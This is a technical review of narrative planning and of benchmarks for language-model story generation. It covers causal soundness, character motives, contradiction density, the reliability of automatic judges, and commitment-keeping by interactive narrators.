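Porteous, Cavazza and Charles (2010), in *Applying Planning to Interactive Storytelling*, used such goals to generate versions of *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Antonio borrows money from Shylock and agrees to forfeit a pound of flesh if he can't repay it. Every version must include the sealing of the bond, its forfeit and the dispute in court. Other required situations depend on whose point of view the user chooses. When the story presents Shylock as a victim, it includes his response to the news that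 his daughter has eloped. A version that presents Antonio as a risk-taker emphasises how casually he accepts the danger.

The program treats each required situation as the goal of a small planning problem. It solves one, uses the resulting state as the start of the next, and finally plans for the ending. This produced stories of more than 40 actions, with an average response time within the 1.5-second limit that Porteous and colleagues had set for an interactive system. If a user changes something in the story's world, the program has to replan only the current segment.

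But it plans each segment without considering what later ones need, so an early segment can destroy something a later one depends on. A causal-link planner that built the whole story as a single plan would detect this as a threat. According to Porteous, in *Planning Technologies for Interactive Storytelling*, if the segment-by-segment planner can't reach a required situation, it continues with the next one. This keeps the story moving but may leave out a scene the author asked for. In the published *Merchant of Venice* tests, however, every story included all the situations the program had selected.

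### What the guarantee costs

IPOCL took about 12.3 hours to find its Aladdin story. The search is large because the planner has to choose motives as well as events. Suppose an action has *e* effects, *a* characters who must intend it, and *b* ways to fill its roles. Each character may want any one of the effects or be acting for some further purpose, so the planner has up to *b*(*e* + 1)*ᵃ* options. *Marry* has six effects and two participants, and the wedding could take place at the castle or on the mountain, so the first decision had 2 × 7² = 98 options. The finished story was 82 decisions deep.

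The figure of 12.3 hours exaggerates the difficulty because about 11.6 of those hours went on garbage collection, the computer's reclaiming of unused memory. The search itself took roughly 40 minutes. But the figure also understates the difficulty, because Riedl and Young had to guide the search with rules written for this particular story, including a heavy penalty for any character goal that wasn't on a short list of acceptable ones. Without such rules, the program ran out of memory before finding a story. The planner worked out how the characters' motives fitted together after people had narrowed down what those motives could be.

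Haslum showed that much of the delay came from the search method. He translated the intentions into ordinary facts and preconditions, which let a standard planner solve the Aladdin problem in about 45 seconds. When he added three actions and a few objects that weren't directly relevant to the ending, the time rose to nearly 30 minutes. The original problem contained almost nothing except what the intended story required. A richer world gives the planner many more events to consider, even if the author requests the same ending.

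Ware and Young report that Glaive solved the Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds. This time doesn't directly measure how much better its algorithm is than IPOCL's, because Glaive ran on a newer computer and used a different encoding of the problem, with a shortest solution of 11 steps rather than IPOCL's 13. In a more informative comparison, Ware and Young kept Glaive's encoding but replaced its method of estimating the remaining distance to a solution with one from a general-purpose planner. The program then failed to find a story after almost five minutes.

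Glaive estimates how many steps a story still needs by taking the larger of two numbers: the steps the author's ending still seems to require, and the steps it would take to explain the actions that don't yet have a motive. It also ignores any action that could never serve one of the acting character's current goals. Glaive therefore uses the characters' motives to reduce its search, whereas in IPOCL they made the search much larger.

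Glaive is fast enough to run inside a game. Ware and Young (2015) describe one in which it generates the story as the player acts out a plan for a goblin and then watches other characters thwart it while pursuing their own goals. But Glaive's speed is uneven. In the 2014 tests, it failed on two of eight problems. One was a heist that needed at least 31 steps. The other used the same game world as a problem Glaive had solved in a third of a second, and its shortest solution was only one step longer.

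Narrative planners are difficult to compare because they don't all solve the same problem. Ware and Siler point out in *The Sabre Narrative Planner* that Glaive doesn't represent what characters believe, whereas some other planners do. Porteous also notes that the field lacks standard test problems.

With a faster search, someone still has to describe the story's world. The *Merchant of Venice* program needed about 200 hand-written actions and 150 possible intermediate goals for a single subplot. A planner's guarantee also covers only the facts in that description, so the planner can protect the doctor's lack of an alibi only if the description includes alibis.

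## Language models tested on narrative planning problems

A language model is not guaranteed to reach an ending. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested how often models produce a story that would meet a planner's requirements. They gave models three problems from the planning literature and checked the answers with a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formal rules can all hold at once.

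Each problem adds a requirement to those of the one before. Secret Agent tests causal soundness. An agent must collect a gun and a key, get past a guard and kill a mastermind, and the shortest solution has seven steps. Aladdin also requires every deliberate action to belong to a frame of commitment, and its shortest solution has 12 steps. Western adds a conflict between characters' plans, and its shortest solution has six steps.

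The prompt described the world, the required ending and every available action in ordinary English. Where a problem involved motives or conflict, the prompt included the formal definition. The model then had to answer with a list of actions. Each model made 30 attempts at each problem, with these numbers of successes:

| Model | Secret Agent | Secret Agent, with feedback | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
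| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. All six are several generations old by late 2026.

In the feedback condition, the model proposed one action at a time. The solver carried it out in a simulated world and returned either the new situation or an error message, for example that two places are not connected. This more than doubled GPT-4o's score, but a successful run used about 5,000 tokens instead of 900. Wang and Kreminski tried feedback only on Secret Agent, so the table doesn't show whether feedback would also have helped with motives.

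On larger Secret Agent maps, up to 16 by 16 squares, o1 did best at every size without feedback. GPT-4o with feedback did worse than o1-mini without it, so checking every move did not make up for a weaker model.

In the larger Aladdin problems, the king's order had to pass through intermediaries to reach Aladdin. Adding one intermediary made o1 fail much more often. That version has 666 possible actions, about as many as the 608 on a 10-by-10 Secret Agent map, where o1 did far better. Problem size therefore doesn't explain the difference, although finding a route across a grid may be an easier kind of search.

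The larger Western problems had one fewer dose of medicine than adventurers, so a conflict arose only if every adventurer was bitten and tried to get a dose. On these problems, o1 handled up to 12 characters, but its success dropped sharply from two to three characters and from 10 to 12.

### How the plans failed

On larger maps, the models' plans still had the agent fetch the gun and the key before passing the guard, but they left out some of the moves in between. The models kept the goal and the outline of the plan but failed to track where the agent was.

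When GPT-4o received feedback, it sometimes sent the agent towards the gun, then the key, then back towards the gun, and never completed the mission. This comes closest to losing a goal, though the model lost a subgoal. In Bratman's account, an agent keeps an intention unless it has reason to reconsider, and nothing had happened to justify turning back. The simulated world recorded where the agent was and what it carried, but not which object it was going to fetch. Unless the model inferred that from somewhere else, it had to choose again at every step.

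Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were causally sound. In one, Aladdin has a valid motive for killing the dragon, which threatens him, but he then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no reason established in the plan. The plan kept to the author goal but broke the prompt's explicit rule against bringing in outside motives. Claude 3.7's trouble with Western looks more like a misread definition. A non-executed action had to be one that would fail if the character attempted it, but the model tended to use actions that a storyteller could merely describe as failing.

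Other plans met the definition of conflict in unintended ways. Wang and Kreminski's solver allowed two non-executed actions to conflict without checking whether either was possible. Characters could therefore clash over the medicine just by thinking about taking it, without walking to the store. In another plan, a parent takes the medicine from a bitten child to heal the child, which conflicts with the child's own plan to use it. These plans achieve the stated goal, and as with the princess who locks herself in the tower, the fault is in how the goal was stated. Some of the odd plans were technically correct, so o1's 20 successes on Western may include stories that few readers would accept.

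Only the agent's wavering between the gun and the key looks much like goal drift. The benchmark is not a strong test of drift, because the original problems need at most a dozen steps and the goal is never far back in the context.

### Planners that consult a language model

A planner can rule out skipped steps and impossible actions if it controls the story's world and uses the language model only for advice. Farrell and Ware, in *Large Language Models as Narrative Planning Search Guides*, combined GPT-3.5 with Sabre, a planner that also tracks what each character believes. At each point in the search, the program describes the story so far in English and asks the model for two things that could happen next. It then converts these suggestions, and all the actions that are actually possible, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together.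 The distance of an action *a* from the set of suggestions *S* is

d(*a*, *S*) = min over *s* in *S* of [1 − (1 + cos(*a*, *s*)) / 2],

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. An action that matches a suggestion exactly has distance 0. The program always extends the partial story with the lowest total distance, so it may explore a long story that follows the advice before a short one that doesn't. Farrell and Ware ask for two suggestions because a single one tends to favour the hero, and the search could then miss the outcomes that explain what the villain does.

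They compared the guided search with one that tries all the shortest stories first. On all 13 problems they analysed, the guided search examined fewer partial stories before finding an ending. On nine of them, a larger share of the actions it examined were also ones that Sabre could explain by the characters' goals and beliefs. In a mystery called Basketball, it examined 31 partial stories instead of about 1,260, and the share of explained actions rose from 17 to 90 per cent. On Secret Agent, which is mostly route-finding, it examined 60 instead of 326, but the share fell from 44 to 25 per cent.

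Each result comes from a single run, and the guided search failed to finish two further problems within its limit of 5,000 partial stories. The search also looked up the explained actions in a table that Sabre had computed beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that the model guided the search well, but not that the model and search together can replace Sabre.

Models have been less useful for estimating how far a story is from its ending. In *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, Senanayake and Ware (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to complete partial stories as briefly as possible and compared the lengths of its continuations with the true distances. Standard planning estimates were more accurate on 10 of 11 problems. In a problem about lovers who exchange gifts, the model often had one character give something to another when the two were not in the same room.

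*Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) leaves the ending entirely to the planner. The Sabre planner normally justifies an action by searching for a plan that the character could believe in, so it has to solve a smaller planning problem for almost every action. The paper's program, Halberd, instead uses a language model to identify which possible actions the characters have a reason to take, and discards the rest.

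This reduced the number of story states examined from about seven million to a few thousand. But each question to the model took so long that the total time rose from three hours to almost five with the fastest model and to 65 hours with the slowest. Halberd also failed to find three to five of the 25 stories requested, depending on the model. If the model rejects an action that an ending needs, the planner can no longer reach that ending.

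Readers said that 79 per cent of the actions in Sabre's stories made sense, compared with 68 per cent in Halberd's. This difference is weak evidence because the readers agreed little with one another. Other readers, who had to choose between two stories, split 90 to 89.

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, give the model more freedom. If a player of their interactive *Little Red Riding Hood* types something that matches no existing action, the model writes a new action with its own preconditions and effects, and the program carries it out only if the preconditions hold. One version can also repair a story by searching through events that the model proposes for a sequence that makes the ending reachable again. But this repair starts only when no action is possible, so the story may keep moving away from its ending as long as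 something can happen next.

### Do stories leave out the motives?

Wang and Kreminski noticed that o1 rarely invented paths that weren't on the map but kept inventing motives. They speculate that this comes from the training text. Stories report what characters do, usually without stating the intention behind each action, and many are deliberately ambiguous, so a model that learns from them might learn little about how intentions produce actions.

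Training on ordinary text can't fully explain these results, because GPT-4o and o1 both learned from large amounts of it, but GPT-4o solved Aladdin in none of its attempts and o1 solved it in 14. Training for reasoning probably accounts for much of that difference, although o1-mini also had such training and never solved the problem.

The hybrids also suggest that models learn a good deal about motives. GPT-3.5 solved none of Wang and Kreminski's problems, yet its suggestions usually led Sabre towards actions the characters had reason to take. In Halberd, the program told the models each character's goals and beliefs, and Sabre's method could justify between 70 and 85 per cent of the choices the models approved. The highest figure came from the only reasoning model. These figures count only the actions in finished stories, so they leave out sensible actions that a model rejected.

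The models' performance seems to depend heavily on familiar roles. When Farrell and Ware scrambled the names in one problem without changing its logic, so that a bandit wanted to have some dirt at a basketball court, the share of explained actions fell from 75 to 33 per cent, slightly below that of the unguided search. GPT-3.5 apparently relied more on what heroes and bandits usually want than on the characters' goals as stated in the prompt.

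The Aladdin problem can lead to the same mistake. Dueifi and Eger left it out of their experiments because the names Jasmine and Genie were enough to make ChatGPT recall the well-known tale. A model can then take every character's motives from the tale, whether or not the plan has established them.

A narrower version of Wang and Kreminski's explanation therefore fits the evidence better. Models learn from stories what characters typically want, but not the planner's rule that a motive counts only if an earlier event in the same plan has produced it. Human readers don't apply that rule either, since they readily fill in motives. One could test this explanation by giving the Aladdin characters unfamiliar names and writing their intentions as ordinary facts and preconditions, as Haslum did for planners. If a model then did as well as it does on a Secret Agent problem of similar difficulty,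 the obstacle was the rule rather than a lack of knowledge about motives.

### What newer models can do

Models have become much better at classical planning, where only causal soundness matters. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems based on an international planning competition and checked every plan with a validator. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234, using far less computing. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Replacing all the names with random strings reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's total to 231 and GPT-5's to 152, so models still depend on familiar words, though less than they used to.

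Language models still have some trouble with goals that interfere with one another. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rearrange towers of blocks. The model found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks, though it failed on others. When two target blocks shared a tower, it succeeded about as often, but its plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary.

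Formal tools still help some models but not others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 per cent of problems from a standard benchmark with or without a pipeline built on PDDL, the usual formal language for planning problems. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the pipeline; with it, the model reached 100 per cent on three of four problem sets.

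Acting step by step can be harder than writing out a whole plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that the best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of solvable problems when it submitted a complete plan, but at most 40 per cent when it acted one step at a time. In principle, an agent acting step by step could do at least as well by making the plan first and then carrying it out. But the agents seldom checked the current state before changing it, and a single impossible action ended the run. By contrast, GPT-4o improved with step-by-step feedback on Secret Agent, partly because the solver reported what was wrong and let it continue.

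When a goal was impossible, the systems in this test also recognised this less than ten per cent of the time. Cohen and Levesque consider impossibility a good reason to give up a goal, so these systems failed by persisting with goals they should have dropped, rather than by drifting. The four models tested included the small and rather old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may well do better.

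None of these newer tests requires characters to have reasons for what they do. A model that can write a valid 200-step plan should have little trouble with the events of a 12-step Aladdin story, but most of o1's failed versions already got the events right. Only rerunning the Aladdin and Western problems with current models would show how much better they have become at giving each character a motive.

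## Consistency, coherence and goal adherence in long stories, and how they are measured

A logic solver can do an exact check of a story if somebody has written down every fact and action in its world. Novels don't come with such a list, so researchers have to decide what to look for. Most look for contradictions, but a long story can also fail by being incoherent or by straying from its goal.

Suppose a user asks for a mystery in which the doctor is the murderer. A language model writes a book in which the dates, names and alibis all agree, but the last chapter proves that the gardener did it. The story is consistent because no part contradicts another, but it fails on goal adherence because the murderer isn't the one the user asked for.

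A second program's story meets the requested goal by unmasking the doctor on the last page, but it repeatedly contradicts itself. The colonel dies on a Tuesday and again on a Friday, and the woman described as his widow has never been married.

Now suppose the user asks for a story with a storm, the sale of a boat and the doctor's confession, in that order. The program supplies all three without contradicting itself. But the story lacks coherence, because its events don't connect. The storm has no effect on the sale, and nothing leads the doctor to confess.

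A causal-link planner ensures consistency, coherence and goal adherence, at least for the facts in its description of the world. A language model can lose any one of these and keep the other two, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Counting contradictions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a test of consistency called ConStory-Bench. It consists of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a premise, some supply an opening or an outline, and 395 fix both the beginning and the ending. The researchers sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

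| Category | Errors it includes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | conflicting dates or durations, people in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | contradictory memories, knowledge a character could not have, abilities that fluctuate or that a character forgets |
| World-building | broken rules of the story's world, breaches of social norms without consequences, changing geography |
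| Facts and details | changes in appearance, names or quantities |
| Narrative and style | unexplained shifts of viewpoint, tone or style |

OpenAI's o4-mini is the judge. It searches each story for one category at a time, compares suspicious passages in pairs, and must quote the evidence for each contradiction it reports.

Longer stories offer more opportunities for error, so Li and colleagues use consistency error density, the number of detected contradictions per 10,000 words. For a story with *e* errors and *w* words, it is

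density = *e* / (*w* / 10,000).

Three contradictions in an 8,000-word story give a density of 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density over its stories, so a short story counts as much as a long one. A single contradiction in an 800-word story gives a density of 12.5.

These are some of the published scores:

| Model | Density | Average words | Average errors per story |
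|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 made about one detected error in every eleven stories. MiniMax-M1 made as many errors per story as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its stories were a sixth as long. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were only about 1,200 words long when the request was for at least 8,000.

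Density doesn't penalise a story for stopping early. Error-free stories of 800 and 8,000 words both score zero. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each request by *w* / (1 + *e*), which gives these two stories 800 and 8,000 points. This measure rewards length whether or not the extra words improve the story.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do very well on the same test. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the official procedure with 20 stories per setting. They detected no errors in GPT-5.4-nano's stories, which averaged about 4,100 words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another recent model, had an error density of 1.07 at a similar length. Twenty stories are too few to show that a model never contradicts itself, but they suggest that the test is becoming too easy at this length.

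### Where the errors occur

In ConStory-Bench, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of words. This is slower than one might expect, since each new sentence can contradict any earlier one. If growth is proportional, a long story has more contradictions than a short one but no more per page. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. ConStory-Bench also requested about the same length every time, so the stories that happened to come out longer may differ from the shorter ones in other ways too.

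Errors of fact and detail were the most common overall, followed by errors of timeline and plot. Factual errors tended to appear in the same stories as errors of characterisation (a correlation of 0.30), while errors of style were almost unrelated to other kinds of error. For most models, error density was highest when the request gave only a premise, because the model then had to invent all its own facts and had more of them to keep consistent.

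Li and colleagues also recorded where in a story each contradiction falls. For most of the seven subtypes they examined, the original fact appears on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through the story, and the contradiction at 34 to 49 per cent. The gap is widest for contradictions about dates and geography, at about 30 per cent of the story. For contradictions in viewpoint it is about five per cent, so these look like local mistakes rather than failures of memory.

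The paper describes contradictions as clustering around the middle of a story, between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through, but most of the averages it reports are a little earlier. They are also earlier than chance would suggest, since the later of two points picked at random would on average fall two-thirds of the way through. This counts against the simple idea that a model forgets more and more as it writes, which should put most contradictions near the end. However, a judge that reads the opening more carefully than the rest would produce the same pattern.

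One further finding concerns the model's uncertainty as it writes. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the most likely candidates have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, one bit when two are equally likely and two bits when four are. Li and colleagues measured it in stories written by two Qwen models. In the smaller model, average entropy was 1.07 bits over the whole text and 1.28 bits in the passages containing errors, an increase of 19 per cent. In the larger model, the increase was 12 per cent.

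They propose running a check when entropy is high, while the model is still writing. This is plausible, but they compared the erroneous passages with the whole text rather than with similar, correct passages. Names, dates and numbers can take many values in any story, so entropy may be high there even when the model gets them right. The experiment also doesn't show how many errors a given threshold would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

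### Why density breaks down on novels

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) found that a judge that reads a whole novel doesn't list every contradiction in it. They applied the measure to stories by an early version of their writing system, NSTAGENT. The judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions in them. Density therefore fell from 1.78 to 0.91, which would look like a great improvement to anyone who saw only the scores.

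ConStory-Bench's released code makes this worse because, according to Wan and Chen, it counts each of the 19 error subtypes at most once per story. A 100,000-word novel therefore can't have a density above 19 / 10 = 1.9, so even one with every kind of error on every page would score better than MiniMax-M1 does on short stories.

Wan and Chen solve this by counting errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words. They insert a marker before the last seven or eight chapters in a story of 20,000 words, the last five at 50,000 and the last four at 100,000. The judge still reads the entire story, but it should report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. In a novel of 40 chapters, a birth date in chapter 38 that conflicts with one in chapter 2 counts, but a conflict between chapters 2 and 20 doesn't. They then calculate the error density using only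 the words after the marker, so the judge has about the same amount of text to search at every length.

With this measure, a book's length alone no longer lowers the density. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from an outline and a running summary, the density rose from 9.2 at 10,000 words to 11.8 at 100,000.

The measure works only if the judge can compare late passages with the start of the book. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in finished stories, some of them about 100,000 words apart. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported 119 in the right category, and the distance between the statements made no difference. A weaker judge had found 93 per cent in the shorter stories but only 53 per cent in the longer ones, so anyone who changes the judge needs to repeat the test. The planted statements were also more explicit and conspicuous than most real contradictions.

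False alarms were a bigger problem. The researchers also planted 24 pairs that did not conflict, and the judge reported a contradiction of the expected type in six of them. The judge reported each real contradiction under about four subtypes on average, so a count of reports can include the same mistake several times.

The fixed window has two other weaknesses. It covers only the last tenth of a 100,000-word novel, so a book with many errors in the middle but few at the end can score well. And one subtype, abandoned plot elements, still has to be counted over the whole story, because an abandoned element can first appear anywhere. Dividing those errors by the words in the window gives them more weight as the book gets longer. In NSTAGENT's stories with GPT-5.6 Luna as the writer, their share of all error reports rose from 15 per cent at 10,000 words to 26 per cent at 100,000.

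Scores from the two measures can't be compared. Wan and Chen use a different judge and instructions, and they report both the number of subtypes and the number of individual contradictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 1.07 in *ConWriter*, scored 6.2 by subtypes and 9.3 by contradictions when Wan and Chen had it write a whole story in one go. Their stories were about twice as long, but the scores are per 10,000 words, which is supposed to adjust for length.

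Even small changes to a judge's instructions can affect how many errors it reports. In one check on 20 stories, Wan and Chen's judge reported nearly three times as many errors after they added the marker that its instructions referred to. About the same proportion of the reports were correct, so most of the additional reports were real errors that the judge had previously missed.

### How far to trust the judge

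To validate their judge, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The judge found 550 of them, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14 to 17 per cent of the errors, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. They earned a dollar per story and reviewed all 200 in two days, so their results are a poor guide to what a careful editor would find.

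If the judge misses real errors at the same rate, the true densities are nearly twice the published ones. False alarms make the published densities too high, and they matter most for the best models. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares human and automatic judgments of 36 stories written for ConStory-Bench requests. Human readers confirmed five errors, with each subtype counted at most once per story. The automatic judge found four of these and reported four more that the readers did not accept.

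Four false alarms in 36 stories is 0.11 per story, slightly more than the total of 0.09 that Li and colleagues detected for GPT-5. If their judge makes false alarms at a similar rate, most of the errors it detected for GPT-5 may not be real. But human readers miss many errors, so some of the reports they rejected may have been correct.

Two of the examples Li and colleagues present as successful detections look doubtful. In one, a narrator says he has been hitching rides since he was twenty-one, ten years before the millennium, and later tells someone he has done it for about six years. These statements agree if the conversation takes place around 1996. In the other, an opera house is a ruin in one passage and full of life in another, but the second passage begins "It happened on a night when", which sounds like a flashback.

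Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested directly whether models can find plot holes. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. If *F* is the set of all the story's statements, then φ is an error when

*F* without φ ⟹ not φ.

Readers also use their knowledge of the world, so the full definition adds what they can reasonably assume.

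To create plot holes, the researchers took a fact from the first act of a human-written story and had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. Human annotators checked the results and accepted 207, which the researchers mixed with 207 unaltered stories. The model being tested had to detect whether each story contained an error and, for full credit, identify a sentence on each side of the contradiction.

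On these stories, which averaged 731 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right yes-or-no answer 76 per cent of the time, as did a group of English undergraduates. Most other models did worse. On stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model, o1, was right 61 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Longer reasoning usually didn't help the reasoning models.

These models are now old, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's near-perfect result on planted statements suggests that judges have improved. However, the tasks differ in difficulty. Wan and Chen planted two plain statements that conflict, while readers can notice many plot holes only after working out what a fact implies.

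The false alarms in this study help explain why automatic judges report too many inconsistencies. Models treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, miscounted the characters still alive and flagged magic in fairy tales as an error. The undergraduates seldom made such mistakes, and their errors mostly came from overlooking details.

Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector on stories written by models. It flagged plot holes in 14 per cent of classic tales and in 27 to 53 per cent of modern retellings, depending on the model. It also flagged more plot holes in summaries than in the originals. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is asleep and then in pursuit. Losing this connection, which a planner would call a causal link, created a contradiction. Poor coherence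 can therefore sometimes show up in a test of consistency.

Model judges are even less reliable at rating a story's quality. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that none of the models it tested consistently rated coherent stories above incoherent ones, which contained contradictions like the one in the title. Yet the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds of story, so the models encoded the difference even though their ratings didn't consistently reflect it.

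*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with experts on several kinds of long text. Average accuracy was 56 per cent overall and 58 per cent on creative writing, where the judge had to choose the better of two pieces and guessing would give about 50 per cent. Some judges depended heavily on the order of the texts. GPT-4o-mini changed its choice in 79 per cent of the creative-writing pairs when the researchers swapped the two pieces. Longer pieces were not always harder to judge. Perfect agreement is not to be expected because taste in fiction varies, but these figures are a good reason to prefer a judge that has to quote two conflicting passages, because a person can check the quotations.

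### What these tests miss

ConStory-Bench, the fixed-window measure and the plot-hole test all measure consistency. They capture coherence only where a missing connection produces an error that a judge can identify, such as an effect without a cause. In the story with the storm and the boat, a judge might object to the unexplained confession, but it would have no reason to object that the storm changes nothing.

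The taxonomy almost entirely omits goal adherence. The closest subtype is abandoned plot elements, which covers questions a story raises and never answers, but those questions may have nothing to do with the request. For example, if the request names a murderer other than the gardener, a mystery that convicts the gardener can answer every question it raises and still fail to follow the request.

ConStory-Bench contains requests that could test whether a model writes the ending it was given. One of the 395 requests with a fixed ending asks for a story that ends with a young man standing in a moonlit quad, having decided whether to tell his new girlfriend about his past with her friend. If the story ended with him on a train home instead, but contained no contradictions, its contradiction density would still be zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower density on requests with a fixed ending than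 on bare premises (0.40 against 0.67), while GPT-5 had a higher one (0.19 against 0.11). Neither result shows how often the model wrote the requested ending.

Wan and Chen also used a test called WritingBench, which does take the request into account: a judge derives five criteria from each request and scores the story on each from 1 to 10. For a story that had to be entirely in dialogue, one criterion penalised any narration. That measures goal adherence, but the final score averages it with criteria such as how subtly the story reveals a stranger's purpose. Average scores stayed between 8.9 and 9.3 from 10,000 to 100,000 words for both of the writing methods compared at those lengths. A fair number of stories could have the wrong ending without changing these averages much.

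If a story is meant to reveal in its last chapter that the doctor is the murderer, a judge could easily check the ending, but would find it harder to tell whether the preceding 300 pages served it. A direct test of goal adherence therefore needs conditions to check along the way as well as at the end. NCP-Bench takes this approach with interactive stories.

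## Keeping commitments under pressure: interactive stories and acting agents

In an interactive story, a player types what one character does, and a language model narrates what happens next. The player may demand a confession in the first scene or walk away from the plot, so the model has to bring the story to its ending without controlling that character. Drama managers had the same problem, and so does an AI agent that receives messages from people who want something different from what its user asked for.

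Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, turned plot summaries of 100 films into a test called NCP-Bench. For each film they chose a character for the player, used an automatic pipeline to draw up a specification, and had human experts check it. An average specification lists 17 facts that hold at the start, 15 plot steps in order and 12 narrative commitments. The commitments are of three types:

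- An invariant must stay true for part of the story. For example, the player remains undercover until somebody exposes him.
- An ordering requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before its betrayal.
- An achievement must come about for the story to succeed, such as the player obtaining the evidence.

A causal-link planner enforces conditions much like these by protecting links, ordering steps and working backwards from the author's goals. The narrator in NCP-Bench has the list of plot steps in its prompt and has to meet the conditions through the text it writes.

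Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the hero. It sees only the story so far and looks for plausible actions that will cause trouble, such as accusing someone before there is any evidence. The *Iron Man* story starts with Tony Stark at a weapons demonstration in Afghanistan, before he has built any armour. If the player announces that Stark is putting on the armour and flying away, a narrator that goes along with this contradicts the starting facts. It also breaks an ordering commitment, because Stark's forced labour in the workshop has to come before the armour. The narrator may block the action, but it has to acknowledge what the player tried to do.

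Gemini 2.5 Flash also audits every reply for conflicts with the established facts, the commitments and the player's input. It checks any conflict a second time before confirming it, and the first confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise, the auditor updates the list of facts and the story continues until it has met every achievement commitment or reached 100 turns.

### How long the stories held together

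Each model narrated all 100 films, with these results:

| Narrator | Average turns | Plot steps reached (%) | Commitments satisfied (%) | Fact conflicts (% of runs) | Commitment conflicts (% of runs) | Player-input conflicts (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
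| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 65 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 66 | 54 | 11 |

A single reply can contain more than one kind of conflict, so the last three columns can add up to more than 100.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, lasted longest. After 20 turns, 42 per cent of its stories were still free of conflict. If the chance of a conflict were the same on every turn, that chance *h* would satisfy

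(1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.42,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.042, or about 4.2 per cent per turn. The average run would then last about 23 turns. The actual average was 32.9, so the chance can't have been the same across all turns and stories. Even if every early failure had happened on turn 20, the surviving stories must have lasted at least another 31 turns on average to produce that figure.

One likely reason is that some films are harder than others, and their stories fail early. Another is that a narrator can avoid conflicts by hardly moving the plot. GPT-5.2 kept *Iron Man* going for 73 turns but reached only the first of its 13 plot steps. DeepSeek-V3.2's runs were half as long on average as GPT-5.2's but got further through the plot. A story can therefore stay consistent for many turns while making little progress toward its author's goal.

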